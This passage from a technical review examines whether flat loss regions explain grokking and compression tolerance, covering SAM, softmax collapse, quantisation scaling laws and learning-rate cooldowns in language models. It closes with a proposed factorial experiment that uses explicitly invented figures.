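The *memorising* solution has one unit for each training example. Each unit's incoming weights are r times its example, its bias is −r(d − 1), and its output weight is the example's label divided by r. On that example, w·x equals rd, so the unit's activation is r and the network outputs the label. Any other input differs in at least one entry, which lowers w·x by at least 2r and switches the unit off. The network therefore outputs zero for every input outside the training set.

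The *generalising* solution has one unit for each pattern of the first C entries. If C is 2, four units cover all inputs. Each unit has incoming weights of r or −r on the first two entries and zero on the rest, a bias of −r, and an output weight equal to the product of its pattern's two entries, divided by r.

In both networks, exactly one unit is active for each training example. With half the mean squared error as the loss, this gives both the same Hessian trace, r² + (d + 1)/r². The squared norm differs because the memorising network needs a unit for every example. The table uses d = 10, r = 1, C = 2 and 100 training examples. Harwani derives the formulas for the trace, the norm and the memorising network's eigenvalue, and the other entries follow from the same construction.

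| Quantity | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 12 | 12 |
| Squared norm of the weights | 9,200 | 16 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.12 | about 1 |
| Sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ² | 92 | 4 |

In this example, which network tolerates noise better depends on the kind of noise. Equal random noise on every weight does the same expected damage to both, because the traces are equal. Noise proportional to each weight does 23 times as much damage to the memorising network, mainly because of its large biases. A worst-case error of fixed length does more damage to the generalising network, where many examples depend on the same unit.

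### When SAM leaves the memorising solution

Harwani explains the speed-up by the stability of the memorising solution. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηℓ at each step, where ℓ is the curvature in that direction. If ℓ exceeds 2/η, the distance grows and training leaves the minimum. SAM takes its gradient from a point slightly uphill, which in a quadratic approximation acts like a higher curvature:

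ℓ × (1 + γℓ)

Here γ increases with SAM's radius. If η and γ are both 0.1, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 20, but SAM only up to 10. Between 10 and 20, gradient descent stays at the memorising solution while SAM moves away from it. In the construction, the curvature rises as r shrinks. Harwani argues that weight decay shrinks the weights until the curvature at the memorising solution enters the range where only SAM is unstable, so SAM escapes earlier than gradient descent would.

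The theorem proves that such a window exists, but not that weight decay leads training into it. Because the output weights are 1/r, shrinking r reduces the total norm only up to a point. With the table's values, the norm is lowest at r ≈ 0.32, where the curvature is about 1, far below the window. A step size of 1.5 and γ = 0.5 would put the minimum-norm solution inside the window, so whether the mechanism works depends on the settings.

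The theorem also does not determine where training goes after it escapes the memorising solution. At the same r, the generalising solution has the higher largest eigenvalue, so SAM would leave it even sooner. The stability argument can explain why SAM disrupts memorisation, but something else must make training settle on the general rule.

### The argument that flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation, but they do not claim that it is sufficient. In their theory, a flat network generalises only if the internal features it computes for the training examples also represent the wider data well and examples with similar features have the same label. A flat network that only memorises is compatible with this view, so Harwani's SAM runs do not refute it.

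They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps with a weight decay of 1, and measured relative flatness in the last layer using the upper bound that Opazo later criticised, ‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²). The bound stayed high during memorisation and fell sharply at about the time the network began to generalise.

They compared this with *neural collapse*, in which the features of each class bunch around one point and the points for different classes spread evenly apart. Bunching began earlier, during memorisation. When Han and colleagues trained an image classifier with a penalty on bunching, the features spread out but accuracy did not change, so neural collapse is not necessary for generalisation, at least in that setting.

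To test the role of flatness, Han and colleagues added a reward for sharpness to the loss. Networks still learned nearly all the training examples but did worse on new ones. On a ten-class set of small images, validation accuracy was about 60%, compared with 78% for ordinary training. After they removed the reward at epoch 200, accuracy recovered to about 78% and the relative flatness measure (lower is flatter) fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They saw similar recoveries in a vision transformer and two small language models.

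This intervention is stronger evidence than the timing alone, but the recovery has more than one possible cause. When the reward was removed, the learning rate was also reset and began to decrease on a schedule, and weight decay was introduced. These later changes did not cause the lower accuracy while the reward was in place.

Their own additional runs weaken the claim that flatness is strictly necessary for generalisation. Relative flatness, which is higher for sharper solutions, stayed high in two runs that still generalised partly. Validation accuracy was just under 78% with a reward a tenth as strong, and reached 75% with a tighter limit on the size of the last layer's weights. Harwani's networks are clearer counterexamples. Those trained with weight decay and SAM at radius 1 generalised almost perfectly with a relative flatness of 741, compared with 27 for memorising networks. The more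 accurate image classifiers that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained were also sharper by this measure.

### How confidence changes the measurements

Both sides rely on measures that depend on a network's confidence. As Granziol argued, the factor 1 − ‖p‖² shrinks as confidence grows, so with cross-entropy loss a network can look flatter while its predicted classes stay the same. If a classifier with 97 classes gives the correct class a score 10 higher than each of the others, doubling the last layer's weights lowers relative flatness by a factor of more than 5,000.

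Han and colleagues use this effect to prove that neural collapse leads to flatness. Once the features have collapsed, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the last layer's weights. This makes the relative flatness measure shrink exponentially while the features stay the same, so a network can become flatter by this measure without learning anything more.

The sharpness reward probably worked mainly by reducing confidence. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the length of the feature vector h at 1 and capped the size of the last layer's weight matrix W. They also softened the probabilities in the reward, so that it kept working as confidence rose. The measure is greatest when W is at its cap and the probabilities are equal. With a cap of 50 and ten classes, its maximum is 50² × 0.9, or 2,250. The networks came close to the maximum in every experiment:

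| Network | Classes | Validation accuracy, ordinary | Validation accuracy, sharpness reward | Relative flatness with reward | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 42% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT | 5 | 44% | 38% | over 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2 | 5 | 45% | 37% | over 600 | 720 |

These networks still ranked the right label first on most training examples, but spread the softened probability almost evenly over all the classes. The reward made it hard for them to be confident, which may have impaired learning independently of the width of the low-loss region. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of sharpness from the effect of forced uncertainty.

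Confidence may also partly explain why the SAM-only networks in Harwani's comparison look much flatter than the others. SAM shrinks the gradient, and a network that has memorised its training data can shrink its gradient by becoming more confident. Weight decay limits this by keeping the weights small, but the SAM-only networks were trained without it.

Harwani criticises relative flatness for changing with confidence and prefers the largest eigenvalue, but with cross-entropy the eigenvalue also changes with confidence. Dividing it by the squared norm of the weights does not help. In a network that normalises its signals, doubling the weights leaves the function unchanged but cuts the eigenvalue to a quarter, so correcting for the size of the weights would require multiplying the eigenvalue by the squared norm. Applying that correction to the averages for one-layer networks still leaves the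 generalising ones sharper, but it does not remove the effect of confidence.

### Grokking without weight decay

Overconfidence may also be the reason why networks often need weight decay to grok. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network has fitted its training data, its gradients point largely in a direction that enlarges all the output scores together. This lowers the loss but leaves the predictions unchanged. Eventually the scores become so large that rounding in the computer's arithmetic stops learning:

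1. To turn scores into probabilities, the softmax adds up the exponentials of all the scores.
2. A 32-bit number stores 24 binary digits, so adding less than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1.
3. When the correct score leads the others by about 16 or more, their exponentials can vanish from the sum.
4. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient for the correct class disappears.

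Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*. They trained small networks without regularisation on modular addition and recorded how many examples had reached this state. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalise but stopped improving when the collapse set in. Using 64-bit numbers in the softmax delayed the collapse and let the networks improve further, while 16-bit numbers made it happen sooner. When the networks trained on 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before any improvement on unseen pairs, even with 64-bit numbers.

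They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With this change, networks with two hidden layers grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay or any other regularisation. Their weight norms rose substantially as they generalised. A second method, which removes the part of each gradient that only enlarges the scores, made networks generalise without the usual delay.

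Neither weight decay nor a falling norm is therefore necessary for grokking. Harwani's results suggest that weight decay can still be sufficient with the ordinary softmax. Harwani limits the claim about norms to the AdamW and SAM methods in those experiments. Even where weight decay is sufficient, it may work partly by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue, rather than by determining which finished solution the network reaches.

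Softmax collapse is another possible reason why SAM alone failed. If it had stopped learning in Harwani's unregularised networks, SAM would have had little useful gradient to work with. The very low eigenvalues fit this explanation, but Harwani does not report the networks' scores or confidence. SAM did not lead to generalisation in these runs, but it is unclear whether it would still have failed if softmax collapse had been prevented.

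### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, link grokking to robustness to changes in the inputs rather than the weights. They added Gaussian noise to images of handwritten digits, or to the vectors that represent numbers in modular addition, and measured how much the network's output changed. The change became smaller after the network had fitted its training data. Training with noisy inputs also made generalisation faster.

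They plotted the trace of the Hessian, which fell continuously during training on both tasks, but did not add noise to the weights. The second-order formula implies that random weight noise of a fixed size should do less damage later in training. For modular addition, this prediction has the confidence problem because the loss was cross-entropy. The result for handwritten digits is easier to interpret because the loss was squared error, whose curvature at a perfect fit does not contain the confidence factor. The weights were also shrinking, so neither result shows that the networks became more tolerant of noise proportional to their weights.

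Tan and Huang connect the two kinds of robustness with an inequality for networks that fit the training data exactly under squared error:

average squared sensitivity to the inputs ≤ (squared norm of the weights × trace of the Hessian) / (smallest squared input length)

A small norm and a small trace therefore guarantee that the network is robust to small changes in its training inputs. The inequality does not hold in reverse, so a network that withstands input noise may still be fragile when its weights change.

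They also derive a lower limit on test accuracy from the share of test examples that lie close to a training example. This limit cannot explain test accuracy on modular addition when each number is encoded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Changing one number moves the input by √2, and the theorem covers distances of at most 1, so no unseen pair is close enough to a training pair. Training pairs that differ in only one number would also have the wrong answer, because changing one number always changes the answer.

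### Compressing networks as they grok

A more direct test of tolerance comes from DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, who compressed networks at many points during training. They used small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random seeds. Each compression had four steps:

1. Apply low-rank truncation to each weight matrix where this saves space.
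2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid with a single spacing for the whole network.
3. Reject the result if the training loss has changed by 1 or more.
4. Compress the rounded numbers with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and record the file size.

An automatic search tried different amounts of truncation and rounding and kept the smallest acceptable file. These files were 30–40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. Applying bzip2 directly to the unrounded weights produced files whose size barely changed during training, because they mostly stored random detail that the network did not need.

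In regularised networks, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. In unregularised networks, which never generalised, it generally stayed high. The rise and fall also appeared when DeMoss and colleagues allowed a larger or smaller change in loss. Their results are better evidence about tolerance than Xu's compression tests because they compressed the same network before and after it generalised, while Xu tested only networks that had already grokked. They also truncated the weights themselves, whereas Xu truncated the change since initialisation.

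The main runs used two forms of regularisation besides weight decay. DeMoss and colleagues added random noise to the weights at every training step, which directly trains a network to work with imprecise weights. They also penalised the *spectral entropy* of each matrix, a measure of how evenly its strength is spread over its singular directions. When this is lower, truncation can remove more directions with little error. Both forms therefore encouraged the same tolerance that the compression measured.

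Rounding alone gave less consistent results. The fully regularised networks still showed a rise and fall, but the method did not detect one in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay only. The files were also about twice as large as when truncation was included. So the evidence that grokking makes networks easier to compress is stronger for low-rank truncation than for quantisation. This agrees with Galanti and colleagues' finding that weight decay pulls weight matrices towards low rank.

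The limit on the loss may also exaggerate the difference between regularised and unregularised networks. A highly overconfident network can exceed the allowed rise of 1 with only a few errors, even if its training loss starts near 0. If compression leaves a wrong answer scoring 20 higher than the right one, the loss on that example rises by about 20, so such errors on 5% of the examples raise the average loss by 1. A less confident network could make more errors before reaching the same limit.

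The fall in size at grokking could come from the new solution or from continued regularisation. The timing favours the new solution, because DeMoss and colleagues applied regularisation throughout training and the size still rose during memorisation. But all their regularised networks generalised, so they could not measure how much the same regularisation would have shrunk a network that kept memorising.

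## Whether longer training makes language models easier or harder to compress

Most of the evidence from language models suggests that longer training makes them harder to compress. The Pythia models, for example, needed finer rounding grids as training went on, although small networks became easier to compress when they grokked. The evidence from language models conflicts with the idea that training steadily moves the weights into regions where small changes do little harm, since longer training would then make any network more tolerant. Researchers disagree about whether language models become harder to compress because of the extra data or because of the way developers lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) towards the end.

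Longer training can make a language model less tolerant of compression and still improve the compressed model. The *added loss*, which is the loss after compression minus the loss before it, measures tolerance. The *final loss*, which is the loss after compression, measures how good the compressed model is. Suppose rounding raises a model's loss from 3.00 to 3.10 and, after further training, from 2.90 to 3.05. The added loss has grown from 0.10 to 0.15, but the final loss has fallen from 3.10 to 3.05. More training harms the compressed model only once the added loss grows faster than the loss before compression falls.

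### A scaling law for rounding

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained language models with 30 million to 220 million weights on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights. They mainly used GPTQ, a method that rounds some of a layer's weights and adjusts the rest to offset the error in the layer's output. For a model with N weights, trained on D tokens and rounded to P bits, they found

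added loss ≈ C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × exp(−P/c)

The fitted values of a, b and c were about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.59. Doubling the training data therefore multiplies the added loss by 1.42, while doubling the number of weights cuts it by 21%. Removing one bit multiplies the added loss by 5.4. The second-order formula gives a factor of 4.6 from 4 bits to 3 and closer to 4 at higher precision, so the fitted loss grows somewhat faster as bits are removed. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the architecture and the data, and that the trends matter more than the numbers. They found the same trend with simple rounding to the nearest level and with AWQ, another widely used method.

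Their intuition is that a model trained on more data stores more information in the same weights, so an error of a given size destroys more of it. They also speculate that the curvature of the loss may keep rising during training, or that the network may build later features on earlier ones, in which case damage to an early feature harms everything that depends on it. The law describes only the size of the added loss, so it fits all three explanations.

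The law also implies a turning point beyond which more data makes the compressed model worse. In Kumar and colleagues' fit, the part of the ordinary loss that more data can remove shrinks roughly as 1/√D, while the loss added by rounding grows roughly as √D, so the final loss is lowest where the two are about equal. At 26 billion tokens the removable part is about 0.12, so further training stops helping if rounding adds about that much. Each extra bit of precision multiplies the data needed to reach the turning point by 5.4. They conclude that no realistic amount of data would reach it at 8 bits. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight, they expect noticeable harm at around 5 bits and severe harm below that.

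But their runs with more data also had a longer decline in the learning rate. They used a cosine schedule, which raises the learning rate briefly and then lowers it along a smooth curve for the rest of training. They repeated the test on the smallest model with a straight-line decline, and the added loss still grew with data. That decline also lengthens with the run, so the test could not separate the effect of more data from the effect of a longer decline.

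### Random noise on overtrained models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested tolerance by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights instead of rounding them. A model is "overtrained" when its developers use far more than about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The researchers trained models with 15 million, 30 million and 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, which gave the 30-million-weight model up to about 4,300 tokens per weight. In each layer, they set the noise to a fixed multiple of the spread the weights had before training, so models of the same design received equally strong noise however long they had trained. They repeated the test with several multiples.

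At each noise strength, the increase in perplexity caused by the noise grew steadily with the number of training tokens. As training continued, the perplexity of the noised models first fell because the models were improving, then rose once the growing damage from the noise outweighed the improvement. With stronger noise, perplexity started rising after fewer tokens.

Outliers among the weights cannot explain the damage in these tests, because the tests involved no rounding grid. The longer-trained models must have been more sensitive to errors of the same size. Large activations could still have contributed, since they amplify errors in the weights that multiply them.

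Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns the components of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a component of strength σ lowers the ordinary error by σ², but it raises the expected damage from noise by 2ds²σ, where d is the width of the network and s is the size of the noise. If 2ds² is 0.5, a component of strength 2 removes an error of 4 and adds damage of 1, so the noisy network's error falls overall. A component of strength 0.2 removes only 0.04 and adds 0.1. Each component the network learns therefore makes it less tolerant of noise, and the weak components it learns last make the noisy network worse overall. The learning rate never falls in this model, so learning more components can reduce tolerance without learning-rate decay, at least in a very simple network.

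Their language-model runs do not isolate that cause, because every run lowered the learning rate to zero on a cosine schedule. Curvature only partly predicted the damage. In the 30-million-parameter models, the second-order expansion matched the loss under very weak noise but greatly underestimated the damage under stronger noise.

### Separating the amount of data from the learning rate

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the earlier results mostly reflect the learning-rate schedule. They first used GPTQ to round saved copies of open models to 3 and 4 bits. The models belonged to six families:

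| Family | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 2.5–3 trillion |
| OLMo2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4–6 trillion |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 15 trillion |
| OpenSci | 1.3 billion | 1 trillion |
| Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion |

SmolLM3 is the most informative case because its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. The damage from rounding rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly level through the long constant phase, and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. Kumar and colleagues' exponent would imply that the damage more than triples between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. That comparison is loose because their law describes finished models, and SmolLM3 was still unfinished during the constant phase.

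The open models cannot show that the learning rate caused the jump. In OLMo2, for example, the learning rate's final steep decline coincided with a switch to higher-quality data. Apertus had large, erratic rounding errors from the beginning, which may be a numerical problem. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, mostly with 160 million weights, on up to 100 billion tokens. In their main runs, the learning rate rose briefly, stayed constant, and then fell to zero in a short *cooldown*. They could start a cooldown at any point in the constant phase, so a single run could produce finished models trained on different amounts of data.

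| Comparison | One factor changed? | Effect on rounding damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cooldowns at several points from 12 to 100 billion tokens | Amount of data, if the cooldowns were equally long | About the same after every cooldown |
| Different peak learning rates | Yes | Less damage at higher rates |
| Different weight decay | Yes | Less damage with more decay, but a smaller effect than the learning rate |
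| AdamW against AdamC, which reduces the rise in the gradient late in training | Yes, the optimiser | Almost none |
| Cosine runs of different lengths | No, data and schedule both change | More damage in longer runs |
| Cosine against constant rate with cooldown | No, the whole course of the learning rate changes | Depends on the peak rate |
| Saved copies of open models | No | Sharp rise as the learning rate falls |

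The cooldown comparison is the strongest evidence that the amount of data alone doesn't explain the damage. The data increased about eightfold, which should nearly triple the added loss according to Kumar and colleagues' exponent, but the damage hardly changed. The length of the cooldown is unclear, because the paper gives it as both 1,900 steps and 10% of training, but 1,900 steps is only 1% of the full run.

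They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' test with models of 70 million and 160 million weights. Under cosine schedules, the added loss grew with data, as before. With a constant learning rate and a cooldown, it grew more slowly in the 70-million model and not at all in the 160-million model. The smaller model saw more tokens per weight, so the amount of data may start to matter at higher ratios of tokens to weights. The cooldown comparison reached only about 625 tokens per weight, far fewer than in Springer and colleagues' noise tests.

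The results could be reconciled if compression damage depends on how much training takes place at a low learning rate. On a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of the run. That is about 2.5 billion tokens in a run of 12 billion, but 20 billion in a run of 100 billion. With a cooldown of fixed length, this amount stays the same however long the run is. If so, both sides are partly right, and extra data does the most harm when the model trains on it at a low learning rate.

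In some comparisons, the size of the learning rate matters more than its schedule. A run with a cosine schedule and a much higher peak learning rate was damaged less by rounding, and had a lower loss before rounding, than a run with a constant rate followed by a cooldown.

### Curvature and weight averaging

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the 160-million-parameter model. The Hessian trace stayed nearly level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the cooldown, much as the rounding damage did. The largest eigenvalue rose briefly early in the constant phase, but the other tracked eigenvalues stayed small until the cooldown, when all of them grew. Higher peak learning rates lowered both the trace and the largest eigenvalue.

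Rounding also moved the weights further in models trained at higher learning rates, yet it raised the loss less. The higher rates must therefore have made the loss less sensitive to rounding error. This is better evidence that curvature matters than the matching curves alone, because it separates the two factors in the second-order formula, curvature and the size of the error.

If lowering the learning rate makes a model fragile, a developer might keep the rate constant and average weights instead. For the 160-million-parameter model, the team averaged five copies saved 500 steps apart. The averaged model had a higher loss than models finished with a cooldown before rounding, but its final loss was lower than that of every cooldown model after rounding to 3 bits.

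Later work suggests that this benefit is real but unreliable. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports a test of averaging copies of a 500-million-weight model saved while the learning rate was falling. Averaging cut the added loss by up to 10% with simple rounding but by at most 2% with GPTQ. It had almost no effect when the model trained further with rounding in place, so the developers left it out of their final method.

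Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain why the benefit of averaging varies. They treat each saved copy of the weights as the mean of many repeated runs at that step, plus a random fluctuation. Averaging cancels part of the fluctuation but also pulls the weights back towards earlier positions. An equal average of five copies lags two copies behind the latest and keeps a fifth of the fluctuation's variance. Giving newer copies linearly more weight reduces the lag to 1.3 copies but keeps 24% of the variance. Their theory implies that reducing fluctuation matters more when rounding is coarse, while reducing lag matters more when it is fine. On a 125-million-weight OPT model, the ranking of the two kinds of average did reverse between 4 and 2 bits. Cancelling random fluctuations could also explain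 why averaging helps, so its success is not direct evidence for flatness.

### Attempts to offset the decline

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether developers can keep long-trained models tolerant. They trained models with 20 million to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens. The team, three of whom had also worked on the noise tests, again found that 4-bit rounding and Gaussian noise did more damage after longer training on a cosine schedule. In the 60-million-weight model, SAM reduced the loss added by 4-bit rounding from 0.14 to 0.08 at 24 billion tokens, and by a factor of two to three at the largest token counts. The damage still grew with data under SAM, but more slowly.

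A higher peak learning rate also reduced the damage from rounding in the 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, even at ten times the rate that gave the lowest loss before rounding. When the learning rate was held constant and then lowered, a decline lasting 10% of training gave a better 4-bit model than one lasting 20%, although 20% was best before rounding. This controlled comparison, at a fixed number of tokens, supports the view that a long decline in the learning rate makes models fragile.

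Watts and colleagues then trained two copies of a model with about a billion weights, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell. One copy used the standard optimiser and the other used SAM. Their average benchmark scores before rounding were 43.2 and 42.9. Under 4-bit rounding, the SAM copy's score fell 40% less, even though both drops were measured from 43.2, which slightly favoured the standard copy. Changing the optimiser for a short final stage of training can therefore substantially reduce the damage from rounding, even in a model that has seen thousands of tokens per weight.

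Their curvature results were less consistent. Watts and colleagues found that the second-order expansion usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning a model on new data, whereas Springer and colleagues found that it underestimated the damage from both fine-tuning and strong noise. The two studies used different models, data and sizes of weight change. Rising curvature may well be part of the reason for the decline, but it does not reliably predict the damage from large changes to the weights.

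Training does make networks more tolerant in one respect, which is that rounding error grows more slowly from layer to layer. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026), the relative error in the second half of the network grew 3.1 times more slowly with depth in pretrained language models than in randomly initialised ones. Rounding can still add more loss as training proceeds, because an untrained model predicts the next token hardly better than chance, and even a large error can barely worsen its predictions.

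### What each reading predicts at a constant learning rate

The decline in compressibility may occur because the weights store more information, because a falling learning rate lets them settle in sharper regions of the loss landscape, or because outliers grow. These explanations imply different outcomes for a model trained for a long time at a constant learning rate.

| Reading | During a long constant phase | When the learning rate falls |
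|---|---|---|
| More stored information | Damage grows as long as the model keeps learning | Damage grows if the model learns more |
| Sharper region | Damage stays about level | Damage rises sharply |
| Growing outliers | Damage grows with the outliers | No jump unless the outliers jump too |

The results for SmolLM3 and the 160-million-parameter model mostly fit the sharpness interpretation. Damage stayed nearly level while the learning rate was constant, with a slight increase in the smaller model, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. The trace followed the same pattern.

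The amount of information a model stores, at least as far as loss measures it, cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, models with the same ordinary loss should be about equally fragile, but those trained at higher learning rates lose less from rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw this even in a 7-billion-weight model, which they trained on 250 billion tokens at four different rates and then on 50 billion more as the rate fell. Stored information may still account for the growth that remains in the 70-million model and for part of the rise in the noise tests. It could help explain SmolLM3's results too, because the ordinary loss also changed little during the constant phase and fell quickly at the end. Perhaps the model stored most of its fine detail only once the steps became small enough.

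The outlier explanation fits these results worst. Fixed-size noise did more damage after longer training, even though it involves no rounding grid for outliers to stretch. Higher learning rates reduced the damage from rounding, even though they tend to produce larger activation outliers. But none of these studies tracked the spread of the weights throughout training, and their main rounding tests left the activations at full precision. Outliers could matter much more when activations are rounded too.

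Longer training does not steadily make language models more tolerant of changes to their weights. The best-controlled runs suggest that the final fall in the learning rate (the cooldown) causes most of the loss of tolerance, at least up to several hundred tokens per weight. It is unclear whether the amount of data does substantial harm of its own at the thousands of tokens per weight that developers now use, because no one in this dispute has compared equally short cooldowns at such ratios.

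## How an experiment can separate the three explanations

In the language-model studies, the amount of data and the learning-rate schedule often changed together, and researchers could separate them by holding one fixed. Geometry and weight decay are harder to separate because an experimenter chooses the architecture and weight decay before training, but the shape of the loss around the final weights results from training. Geometry and regularisation are therefore not independent causes, since weight decay may make a network tolerant by changing the geometry.

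### The causal chain

Architecture and training settings can affect compression damage by two routes:

- settings → trained weights → curvature of the loss around them → damage
- settings → trained weights → size and direction of the compression error → damage

If random noise has a fixed size that doesn't depend on the weights, the average damage depends only on the shape of the loss around them, whatever produced that shape. The geometric explanation is therefore true of such noise by definition. To make a substantive claim, its defenders would have to name a particular measure of that shape, such as the Hessian trace, and show that it accounts for the damage.

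Suppose, as an invented example, that networks trained without weight decay survive the deletion of 30% of their weights, and networks trained with it survive 60%. Suppose also that a network trained with weight decay, but somehow given the curvature it would have had without it, would survive 40%. The benefit of weight decay then divides as follows:

| Effect of weight decay | Comparison | Invented size |
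|---|---|---|
| Total | With weight decay against without | 60 − 30 = 30 points |
| Direct | The same, but with curvature kept as it would be without weight decay | 40 − 30 = 10 points |
| Mediated by curvature | With weight decay, its own curvature against the curvature without | 60 − 40 = 20 points |

The direct effect covers every route except curvature. For example, weight decay might make the deleted weights smaller, so that deleting them changes less.

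The total effect is the easiest to estimate. If the experimenter decides which runs get weight decay and keeps everything else the same, the estimate is the difference in average tolerance between runs with and without it. The other two effects require more assumptions because nobody can train the network in the 40% case, so its tolerance has to come from a statistical model. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both curvature and tolerance. The usual models also assume that weight decay does not change anything that affects both. This second assumption is probably false here, because weight decay changes a network's confidence, which affects both the measured curvature and the rise in loss.

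A more modest question is how much weight decay helps when curvature has the same stated value in every network. Estimating this *controlled direct effect* still requires measuring the common causes, but weight decay is allowed to influence them. An ordinary regression on weight decay, curvature and confidence can give the wrong estimate, because adjusting for confidence also removes any benefit that weight decay has through confidence.

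For compression, part of the answer needs no causal assumptions, because the experimenter can measure the error itself. Define a network's sensitivity to a given compression by

rise in loss = ½ × (relative error)² × sensitivity

where the relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the weights. Suppose pruning one matrix causes a relative error of 0.1 and a rise of 0.02 in one network, and a relative error of 0.05 and a rise of 0.0025 in another. The sensitivities are 4 and 2. The damage in the second network is an eighth as large, with a factor of four from the smaller error and a factor of two from the lower sensitivity. This arithmetic is exact, but it leaves open why the sensitivity is lower.

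### Forty training runs

The experiment tests every combination of three choices: skip connections or none, weight decay of 1 or 0, and SAM or ordinary AdamW. Eight combinations with five random seeds each make 40 runs. Skip connections add no weights, so all eight networks with the same seed can start from identical weights and train on identical examples.

Modular addition is a convenient task, but the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied would be a poor test of skip connections. Those networks give their answer at the position of the equals sign, where the skip connection around the attention block carries only a fixed vector. When Nanda and colleagues disabled the skip connection around the next block in a trained network, accuracy did not change. A two-layer transformer would be a better test because its four blocks give 16 paths with skip connections and one without.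 A short pilot should check that the version without skip connections can fit the training data.

The pilot should also be used to choose SAM's radius, because SAM does not always flatten a network trained with weight decay. In Harwani's one-layer networks for modulus 97, a radius of 0.05 lowered the largest eigenvalue on average, but radii of 0.2 and above raised it. The whole experiment would take little compute. Harwani's 400 runs on small transformers took 73 GPU-hours, so 40 runs would take roughly seven, plus the time for measuring curvature and compressing the networks.

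Each run saves its weights at three stages: the end of memorisation, the point when accuracy on unseen pairs first reaches 99%, and a fixed late epoch, such as 40,000. Poor performance on unseen pairs is not enough to identify the first stage. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the general method of addition formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. A copy saved at epoch 9,000 would have the accuracy of a memorising network but already contain much of the general method.

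Some runs may never reach the second stage, and leaving them out would bias the comparison towards settings that happened to work. The experimenter can instead save a copy of each such run at the epoch when a matched run with the same seed generalised. Comparing the two also separates the effect of generalising from the effect of training for longer.

### Five perturbations of the weights themselves

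Xu's compression tests altered the change in the weights since initialisation. Here the perturbations apply to the trained weights, with no retraining afterwards:

1. **Relative Gaussian noise.** Add to each weight a random error in proportion to its size, and average the damage over many draws.
2. **Worst-case noise.** Search for the most harmful error of a given length, again measuring each weight's error relative to its size. The search may miss the true worst case, so it gives a lower bound on the damage.
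3. **Quantisation.** Round each row of each matrix to its own evenly spaced grid, with fewer and fewer levels.
4. **Pruning.** Delete a growing share of the smallest weights in each matrix.
5. **Low-rank truncation.** Keep fewer and fewer of each matrix's strongest singular directions.

In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure sharpness with relative noise of the first kind. Like the other four perturbations, this noise scales with the weights, so a network can't appear more tolerant merely because its matrices are larger.

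Tolerance is the largest perturbation at which the network still gets 95% of its training pairs right. Accuracy on unseen pairs would not work at the first stage, because a memorising network already gets few of them right. The rise in loss is a second outcome measure.

Five perturbations at three stages give 15 measurements of tolerance, and testing three main effects on each gives 45 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance even if none of the factors had an effect. The experimenter should therefore choose the most important comparisons before looking at the results.

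### Calculating the effects

The table gives invented figures for pruning tolerance, the largest share of its weights that the network can lose. Each figure is an average over five seeds.

| Skip connections | Weight decay | SAM | Invented tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20% |
| No | No | Yes | 30% |
| No | Yes | No | 40% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | No | 30% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40% |
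| Yes | Yes | No | 70% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |

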